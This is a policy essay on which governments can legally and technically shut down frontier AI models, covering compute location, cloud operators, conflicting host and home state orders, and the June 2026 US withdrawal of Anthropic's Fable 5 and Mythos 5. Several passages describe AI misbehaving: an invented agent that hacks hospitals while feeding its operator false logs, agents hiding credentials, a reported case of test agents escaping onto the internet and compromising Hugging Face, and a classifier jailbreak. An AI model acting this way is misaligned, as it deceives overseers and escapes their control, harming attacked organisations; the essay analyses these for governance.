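# Jurisdiction over frontier AI: can countries without developers or compute rely on another state's shutdown rules?

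## What does it take to stop an AI system?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, trained with very large amounts of computing power. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models, and people in many other countries use them over the internet. If one of these systems became dangerous, most countries would have to rely on someone abroad, under another government's law, to switch it off.

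### One request, there and back

When an accountant in a country with no AI data centres types a question about a contract into a chatbot, the text passes through a local internet provider and leaves the country by cable. *A Day in the Life of a Prompt*, a white paper by the network-equipment maker Cisco, describes what happens next. A gateway receives the request, and routing software determines where to send it. Ordinary processors split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and schedule the job. Graphics processors, which do the heavy arithmetic, then run the model, and the answer streams back to the accountant a little at a time.

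An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into two phases. During development, the company trains the model, adjusting the weights again and again as the model works through vast amounts of data. During deployment, many copies of the finished model answer requests, a process called inference. Both phases need compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which AI models train and run. But running a model takes far less compute than training it, as *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out. The sites that could run a given model are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to spot than the sites that could have trained it.

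Weights are also easy to copy, since they are a file. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model, even without the developer's permission. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Chips are physical objects, so a government or company can restrict access to them. This is why Sastry and colleagues think it is better to apply controls to hardware than to trained models, which are harder to restrict.

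An accountant who uses an AI model remotely has neither its weights nor the chips it runs on. The accountant's laptop sends text to the model and receives text back, while the model stays in the data centre. If access ends, the laptop keeps only the answers it has already received.

A remote AI service may involve two companies. The developer trained the model, and the operator, often a different firm, runs the data centre or sells cloud computing from it. Amazon's cloud business, for example, sells access to Claude models that Anthropic developed. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that existing rules on AI compute mostly address the developer at the moment training ends, but that once a model is in service, the developer, the company serving it and the user are generally separate parties, and any of them might be causing trouble.

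The country where a request runs can also change. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, a customer of Amazon's cloud service can keep requests in a single region, keep them within a wider geography, or let Amazon route them to supported regions worldwide. Anthropic's own service defaults to "global", which allows a request to run in any available geography, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*. Two questions the accountant asks on the same day could therefore run under two different governments. A government that closes the data centres in its own territory may also only push the work to data centres in another country.

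### Where the model could be stopped

There is no red button to turn off a strong AI system, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), because such systems run across many computers at once. There are still several places to intervene, and different people control them. The table draws mainly on Colgan and colleagues, who rank the possible responses from monitoring up to cutting the power. They worry mainly about AI agents, which are models set up to take actions by themselves over many steps.

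| Stopping point | Who controls it | What a stop there does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The developer, or the cloud company that sells access | Cuts off one customer | An agent may hold passwords and accounts that no human knows about |
| The model | The developer | Ends the service on machines the developer controls | Copies may already run on other machines |
| The data centre | The operator | Turns off the chips | The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
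| The network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the owners of shared data-centre buildings | Isolates the data centre | A single missed connection keeps the system online |
| Electricity | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Cuts grid power to the site | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses compute abroad |

A stop at any of these points can be narrow or broad. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, give the example of disconnecting one chip or an entire data centre. A broader stop cuts off service to more uninvolved users. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, draws similar distinctions. It lists four separate abilities that companies would be required to have: halting inference, ending users'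 access, suspending a particular account, and shutting down the whole system.

The right place to intervene depends on who is running the copy that does the harm. Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a closed frontier model, adapts them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm false logs. The developer is the first company anyone would think of calling, but it can do nothing because the licence gives it no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The data-centre operator could still turn off the machines if someone identified the building they were in.

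For the accountant's country, the developer, operator, chips and power station in the second column of the table are all abroad. The only company its government can reach is the local internet provider, which it could order to block the chatbot. A block would cut off the accountant but leave the model running for everybody else, including anyone using it to attack the accountant's country.

Stopping an AI system requires both the technical ability to interrupt it and the legal authority to do so. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that these are different things and that different people may hold them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days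 later. A victim can therefore sometimes defend its own machines without legal power over the attacker, but removing an intruder from one network does not shut it down.

Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing piece was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Machine coding of incident reports is imprecise, so the exact percentages are probably less reliable than the general pattern that either piece can be missing.

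### Making a rule and carrying it out

The legal requirement is jurisdiction, a state's lawful power over people, property and conduct. International lawyers divide it into three kinds. Jurisdiction to make rules lets a parliament ban companies from offering a model that helps hackers attack hospitals. Jurisdiction to judge lets a court hear the case against a company that offered one. Jurisdiction to enforce lets officials compel compliance by entering the data centre, seizing the machines or ordering the operator to turn them off.

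To make a rule that reaches beyond its borders, a state normally points to some connection with the matter, most plainly territory. The Restatement (Fourth), an influential summary of US foreign relations law excerpted in the online casebook library H2O, recognises a state's power to make law for persons, property and conduct within its territory. It separately recognises the same power over conduct anywhere that has a substantial effect there. A state may also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad on the ground of nationality. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) lists five grounds in all. It treats effects as part of the territorial ground and the victim's nationality as a separate ground.

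When an AI system causes harm across a border, several states can have grounds for jurisdiction at once. The state where the chips are located can claim jurisdiction based on territory, the state where the company is organised based on nationality, and the state where the harm occurs, such as the failure of a hospital's computers, based on effects. All of them may make rules about the same model, and those rules may conflict.

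Enforcement is much more restricted, and the classic statement of the restriction comes from a case about a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the authorities asked the officer of the watch, a Frenchman named Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that only French courts could try a French officer for something done aboard a French ship, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

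In 1927 the court found for Turkey. It reasoned that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it, but that a state acting on its own territory has wide discretion to apply its laws to things that happened elsewhere. Turkey was entitled to treat the offence as committed on the Turkish ship because people had died there.

Lawyers have argued about the second proposition ever since. *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* records that the court itself split six to six and that the president's casting vote broke the tie. *Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, van der Wilt and Santos Vara, 2018) reports that national courts have mostly declined to follow the proposition and expect a state to show a recognised ground, such as territory, nationality or security, before its law applies abroad. Although lawyers dispute how far a state's rules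 may reach, the ban on enforcing them inside another country is settled law.

Turkey was able to prosecute Demons because he came ashore. If the *Lotus* had sailed back to Marseille instead, Turkish law would still have covered the eight deaths, but Turkey would have had nobody to arrest. A country harmed by an AI model in a foreign data centre is usually in the same position. Its parliament can ban the model, and the ban may be lawful on the effects ground. Its courts can hold the developer liable. But its police are not allowed to enter the data centre, and its courts have little to enforce an order against unless the company keeps staff or property in the country.

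### Host, home and distant states

The terms host state, home state and distant state are each relative to a particular frontier model. The host state is where the compute running the model is located, and it can send officials into the building. The home state is the state under whose law the developer or the data-centre operator is organised. It may not send officials into a building in another country, but it can fine the company, prosecute its executives and freeze its domestic accounts until the company turns off the machines itself. A distant state is neither host nor home, but the model can still harm it.

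One country may be both host and home state, as the United States often is, but the roles can also fall to different countries. If a Californian developer serves its model from a French company's data centre in Ireland, then Ireland is the host state and both the United States and France are home states. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centres outside the United States, describes the operator's nationality as a "jurisdictional hook" into facilities abroad. It also cautions that a claim of jurisdiction does not by itself give a state control, which depends on enforcement power, agreements between governments and whether the company cooperates. This caution applies to both host and home states.

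A state that cannot shut down an AI system itself has two conflicting needs from the states that can. It needs them to stop systems that harm it, but to leave running the systems its hospitals, firms and ministries depend on. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) illustrates this dilemma with two events. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In June 2026, a US export control, a rule requiring a licence before technology goes to foreigners, led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, and users in allied countries lost access without warning.

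Any mechanism that makes it quicker to stop a dangerous model also makes it quicker to take away a useful one, so much depends on the shutdown rule, meaning the law or order that requires a model to be stopped, restricted or withdrawn, or requires the ability to do so. The rule determines who may order such action, on what evidence, and perhaps whether harm to foreigners counts as a reason for or against it. Can distant states, which do not write these rules, rely on another state to stop a frontier model that threatens them and to leave alone the ones they need?

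## Whose law reaches the developers and the computers?

A distant state that wants a model stopped, or left running, first has to work out which governments to ask. That depends on where the computers are and where the companies have their headquarters, which are often different countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the making of AI into 137 inputs, from helium to data-centre capacity, and record which of them each country's firms supply and which come from its own territory. Swiss firms have a part in nine inputs, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese firms supply one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection alone proves that a government controls anything.

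### Where the developers and the chips are

Developers in the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated training compute of frontier models as of August 2026, according to the writer Dror Poleg's tally of models in a database from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI's growth. The database includes only a selection of models, and Poleg splits a model with developers in several countries equally among them, so a small country's share could be well off. But only a very large error would change the result enough to give a third country a substantial share. Revenue is a rough guide to whose services the world would miss. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although this comparison largely ignores models that people download and run for free.

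The chips are harder to find. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first attempt to map the public cloud's AI chips, which any paying customer can rent. In October 2023 they searched the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). They listed every "cloud region", a group of linked data centres around one city, and noted which Nvidia graphics processors a customer could rent there. They also interviewed ten experts from government, research and the cloud companies.

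They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. Only 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered the processors. China had 27 of these and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the other 28 countries combined. The best chips were much more concentrated. Only eight American regions and one Dutch region offered Nvidia's newest chip, the H100.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted the countries by the best chip on their territory. The "Compute North" is the United States, China and 15 others that host the H100 or its 2020 predecessor, the A100, both suitable for training large models. The "Compute South" is 13 countries with nothing newer than the 2017 V100, which is slow for training but adequate for running a finished model. Every other country is in the "Compute Desert". On this account, a government in the Compute North could demand an audit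 before a developer starts training on its soil. One in the Compute South could decide which systems run on local machines, but one in the Compute Desert could do neither.

Being in the Compute South probably gives a country less power to stop a model than this suggests. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought that companies put chips near their users because delay spoils services such as voice assistants. But Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) judge in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that delay matters little for most AI use today. If they are right, when a government turns off its local chips, most of the work will move to chips in another country, and its citizens will go on using the same model.

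The census also has a large gap, which it acknowledges. It counted regions rather than chips, because the cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as confidential. A region with a few hundred processors therefore counts the same as one with tens of thousands. The census left out Google's own AI chips and the private clusters that companies such as Meta build for themselves. These limits explain how China could have more regions with AI chips than the United States. When Epoch AI measured the performance of the world's clusters of graphics processors in May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of it and China 15 percent. Australia, Italy and South Korea all belong to the Compute North, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues could find no major AI chip cluster publicly known to be operating in any of them.

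Newer figures show the United States in much the same position. Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone since 2022. In October 2026 it put the American share of the computing power at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including chips made in China. The European Union has less than 5 percent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who add that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The number of data centres is a weaker measure, but it shows a similar pattern. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

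The figures for China are the least reliable. Epoch AI's cluster data for China cover only systems that it could verify, and the Federal Reserve (2026) advises readers to treat them as a lower bound. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute.

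These shares show where a frontier model could run at scale, which matters if an operator or a thief wants to move one. They do not show where the copies are today. None of the shares is specific to frontier models, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers.

### Who runs the machines

The location of the computers doesn't show which companies own or use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Most frontier developers run their models on chips owned by other companies, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* points out. A government that wants to stop a model can therefore often go to either the developer or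 the chip owner.

Richardson and colleagues tried to find out how far this American ownership extends to data centres outside the United States. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies to build them. They checked every result by hand and took nothing directly from the AI's summaries. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, some running and some only planned, with a total reported investment of $360 billion.

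Richardson and colleagues recorded the operator of each project, excluding firms that only lent money or supplied hardware. Chip counts are public for few projects, so they used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. Weighting the projects by investment makes the American share much larger, because American firms run a minority of the projects but most of the expensive ones.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
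|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese firms, in China and abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other firms, in their own country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other firms, abroad | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American firms were the only identified operators, by investment, in 26 countries, and were common in the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East. Chinese firms were the only ones in eight countries, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only five countries had both. A distant state's choice of cloud company therefore often determines whether the United States or China has a claim on its data centres. But in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects for which they could identify no American or Chinese operator.

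The main weakness is in the last row of the table, where more than half of the projects, and over a third of the money, have no known operator, perhaps because the planned projects had not yet chosen one. If we count only investment with a known operator, the American share rises to about 75 percent. But Chinese projects are badly under-reported, so the true American share could also be lower than 48 percent. The search asked about sovereign projects and partnerships with large companies, which tend to be publicly announced, so it may also have missed ordinary commercial data centres that got little publicity.

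### Three-quarters of the world's capacity?

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, that 54 percent of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. If American firms operate 48 percent of the other 46 percent, that adds about 22 percent of the world total (0.46 × 0.48), so US law has some jurisdiction over about 76 percent of global capacity. Using the 56 percent share for AI projects instead gives 80 percent.

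This arithmetic is an illustration, and quoting the result as a measurement would be a mistake. Synergy's 54 percent is a share of the capacity of all hyperscale data centres, the very large sites run by cloud and internet companies, including those that do no AI work. The 48 percent is a share of the money in a sample of announcements, some of it for buildings that do not exist yet. Multiplying the two assumes that a dollar buys the same computing power everywhere and that the sample resembles the rest of the world. The result also depends heavily on the missing operators. If they had the same mix of nationalities as the known ones, the result would be about 89 percent.

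The total also combines two different kinds of power. The United States is the host state for the 54 percent, but only the home state for the other 22 percent, where it depends on the operator to comply. I would not rely on the exact figures, but even allowing for all these objections, no other government has a claim on nearly as many of the world's large computers.

### What a cloud company could do for a government

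A state's legal claim on a cloud operator is useful only if the operator can help apply the state's rules. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues proposed four jobs for cloud operators. They would protect the AI systems in their data centres to a shared standard, record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, verify what AI developers promise about their use of compute, and enforce rules by refusing or cutting off service to customers who break them. For example, if a developer said it had stopped a training run in March, the operator could compare that statement with its own records. Richardson and colleagues suggest that a home state could use its operators abroad to keep records, verify and enforce.

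A state has to enforce its rules to stop anything, and without records it does not know which machines to turn off. Malaysia has had this problem as a host state. According to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026), the minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 1 December that the authorities were struggling to enforce new rules because they lacked proper records of the chip customers in the country. Malaysian officials have every right to inspect chips on Malaysian soil, but the government still had to ask the United States who was buying them. Norway has a simpler approach. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that it requires data-centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capacity and workloads.

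Cloud companies have reasons to dislike keeping records on their customers and policing them. Customers pay partly for confidentiality, and a company that reports on foreign customers to its home government may lose them to a rival that does not. The home state would also learn a good deal from these reports about who computes what in other countries. Those countries might welcome this when they need an attacker traced, but resent it at other times.

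### Does a local data centre give local control?

Many governments have concluded that the solution is to have their own data centres. India's data-centre policy and the European Commission's plan for AI both present domestic sites as a matter of national interest or sovereignty. Richardson and colleagues doubt that domestic sites alone are enough to achieve this. They could confirm a domestic operator for only 11 percent of the investment in their dataset and a foreign operator for about 53 percent, a slight overestimate because it counts Chinese firms inside China as foreign. Dependence on foreign companies also extends beyond operators. American companies had some role, as operator, owner, funder or supplier, in 93 percent of the investment in AI projects, and every AI project that disclosed its graphics processors used American designs.

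Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the same point with the example of a data centre that Microsoft might build in Kenya. Kenya would not automatically control the models there, the chips would still come from abroad, and any version of a model running there would fall behind without regular updates from its developer. They argue that hosting is still useful, because a government can tax a company that has invested in its territory, require it to keep certain data in the country or work with local partners, and send in inspectors. None of this is easy with a company that serves the country from another continent.

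A local data centre gives a distant state much more power to stop a dangerous system than to keep access to a model. Local officials can shut the site and stop whatever runs there, but they cannot make a foreign developer keep supplying the model. They can also stop only the local copies. If the system attacking Kenyan hospitals runs in Virginia, the Kenyan government could use a Microsoft data centre outside Nairobi to bargain, but shutting it would not stop the attack.

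The American companies Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now sell "sovereignty" products that promise countries more independence. Stanford HAI found that these products can increase domestic control over infrastructure, data and the local running of models, but often rearrange a country's dependence. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act goes further by addressing ownership. Tech Policy Press describes four tiers in the act, each with its own requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the work is. A European owner would replace the American operator, but the chips and the model might well still be American.

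### Frontier data centres in the Gulf

In Lehdonvirta and colleagues' October 2023 census, the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions but none of the AI chips they were looking for, which put it in the "Compute Desert". Saudi Arabia had a single region with the old V100 chip. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in both countries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats these as plans that may not come about. If they do, some of the most capable American systems will run in territory controlled by Gulf governments.

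The Emirates attract AI companies mostly because data centres can be up and running there quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries and found that a year's delay would cost an American one about $550 million, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. They estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, whereas an American developer has to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. Emirati officials could presumably use the same power to have a data centre disconnected, so what attracts the companies also makes it unusually easy for the host state to shut a data centre down.

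War has already interrupted the buildout. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the structures and cut power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Iranian state media said that the Bahrain site had been supporting American military and intelligence work. The pre-war timelines may be too optimistic. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a short war would leave the Emirates slightly behind the United States as a place to build data centres, and a long one would drop it from first to sixth of the ten locations compared. A country that relies on a Gulf data centre is exposed to Iranian attacks as well as to Emirati and American law.

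Brookings, writing from the American side, is concerned that a host government may lawfully compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, and that once enough American AI depends on foreign sites, the hosts will have leverage that is hard to undo. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's compute to the oil exporters of OPEC. They think even a single-digit percentage share would do real harm if its host could credibly threaten to take it offline.

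Those drawbacks would also affect people outside the United States. The Gulf is well placed to serve customers in Europe, Africa and the rest of the Middle East, so a hospital in Nairobi could come to depend on a Californian developer's model running in Abu Dhabi. Kenya's government would then have to worry about decisions made in both Washington and Abu Dhabi, rather than in Washington alone as it would today. Either foreign government could stop a dangerous system at that site, but either could also cut off the hospital's service.

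### When host and home state give conflicting orders

Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that cloud companies have to obey the laws of both their home country and the country where the data centre stands. The closest precedent for a clash between the two comes from orders for data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law-enforcement agencies demand data from American companies wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach. Other states have contested such claims. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host countries over any use of its operators abroad, as it did over data after the CLOUD Act.

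Conflicting shutdown orders are harder to reconcile than conflicting data orders. A company can hand over data without taking it away from anyone, and diplomats can resolve a dispute about it later. But a model is either running or not, so a company cannot obey both one state's order to shut it down and another's order to keep it running.

Suppose an American company runs a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, and the US government orders it to stop while the Emirati government orders it to continue. The company's engineers in California can probably halt the service remotely, and its executives have strong reasons to tell them to because they live within reach of American courts. The Emirati government can fine the local subsidiary and seize the building with the chips inside. The chips would help, but to restore the service the country's hospitals had been using, the government would also need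 a usable copy of the weights and people able to run it. Even then, the copy would become outdated without the developer's updates.

The Emirati government might instead order the model stopped while the US government orders it left on. The Emirati government can send in the police or have the utility cut the power, and the United States may not legally send anyone to stop them. The United States can punish the company for complying, but that does not turn the machines back on. The company can, however, move the work to data centres elsewhere, as cloud customers who choose a "global" setting already allow it to do.

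In both cases, the government that wants the model shut down has an easier task than the one that wants it kept running. If that holds generally, having two governments with power over the same computers makes it more likely that one of them can stop a dangerous model there, but less likely that either can guarantee that a useful one keeps running. The state hosting the computers can stop only what runs on its territory, while the developer's home state can order the company to stop running the model everywhere.

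If an Emirati firm ran the machines and held the weights under licence, an American order to the developer could end updates and technical support, but the existing copy would keep working until the firm or the Emirati government shut it down. This would protect the host country's users better than an American-run site does, but a third country under attack from that copy could no longer get it stopped by persuading the US government alone.

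## What happened when the United States cut off two models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US government, as Anthropic's home state, sent the company a letter. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew two frontier models from customers in every country, including the United States. Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

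### From the letter to the restoration

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything resembling help with a cyberattack.

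Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way round these safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary, and that a 24-hour scramble followed. According to *The Anthropic episode*, in which Christakis reconstructs events from press reports, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, for Americans as well as foreigners, and reportedly gave it ninety minutes to do so, but Anthropic refused.

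Anthropic received the letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. He told the company to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person here means anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The requirement therefore covered a hospital in Lyon, a Canadian programmer on a work visa in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

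Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it disagreed with the order but would comply, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt essentially all new frontier models.

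Anthropic's staff then met officials almost daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because it had few users and the government could approve them by name.

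The government's influence was already spreading beyond Anthropic. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI did this at the administration's request.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the US government. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. The commitments Sobhan lists include nothing for other governments, so if Anthropic caught someone using Fable 5 against a Kenyan bank, it would have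 promised to tell the US government but not the Kenyan government.

### How dangerous was Fable 5?

Lutnick wrote of a risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave Anthropic no details. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the order more fully in public. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused.

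Officials may also have worried about who already had access. Semafor reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a further report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report comes from a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

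Anthropic's account is much less alarming. It said the jailbreak was little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. By 30 June it had reviewed Amazon's report and added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often.

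Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to play down the danger. Its account is still the easier one to check, because Anthropic named models on which others can repeat the test. Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that prompted the alarm was misleading. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for such assessments. On the public evidence, the jailbreak probably gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

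The order could still have been reasonable given what officials knew that Friday. Hoefer argues that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model offers attackers something new may act too late. He contrasts this view with one that would restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good defence only under that second view. Officials will find it easier to restrict any model with a dangerous ability, since they then don't need to know what every rival model can do, but nearly every frontier model has such an ability.

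Christakis criticizes how Washington handled the matter but thinks a credible warning of this kind would have put European authorities under pressure to act too. He describes the order as, in substance, an act of AI-safety enforcement, which Europe has long said it wants.

However, withdrawing a model also creates safety risks. About eighty cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick on 14 June, asking him to lift the restrictions. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, they argued that he had taken the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The fear of acting too late justifies a short stop better than a long one. Testing whether other models could do what Amazon had seen Fable 5 do should have taken only days, but the public lost access to the model for nineteen days.

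### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

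Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter, which is private and takes effect without public consultation. Commerce has often sent these letters to stop chip companies from supplying specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreigner, though it relied on a regulation about a short list of countries. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented.

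Anthropic may not export anything at all when a foreigner uses its models, since the weights stay in the data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), which administers the Commerce Department's export controls, advised a company that selling computing capacity over the internet was a service outside the regulations, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. It added that the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to foreigners who use a program on an American server. It found that no software was exported, though technology might be.

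Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. They help explain why the order had such a wide effect. Commerce had told cloud companies that export law did not require them to ask about nationality, then gave one of them an order it could not follow precisely without having asked.

Commerce could argue that it was controlling technology rather than software. Its "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question counts as such a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

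The government's best reply is probably that people can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. If enough answers can transfer much of what a model can do, access resembles a slow release of the technology. But the Harvard essay notes that engineers can, with effort, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule still expressly excludes that version.

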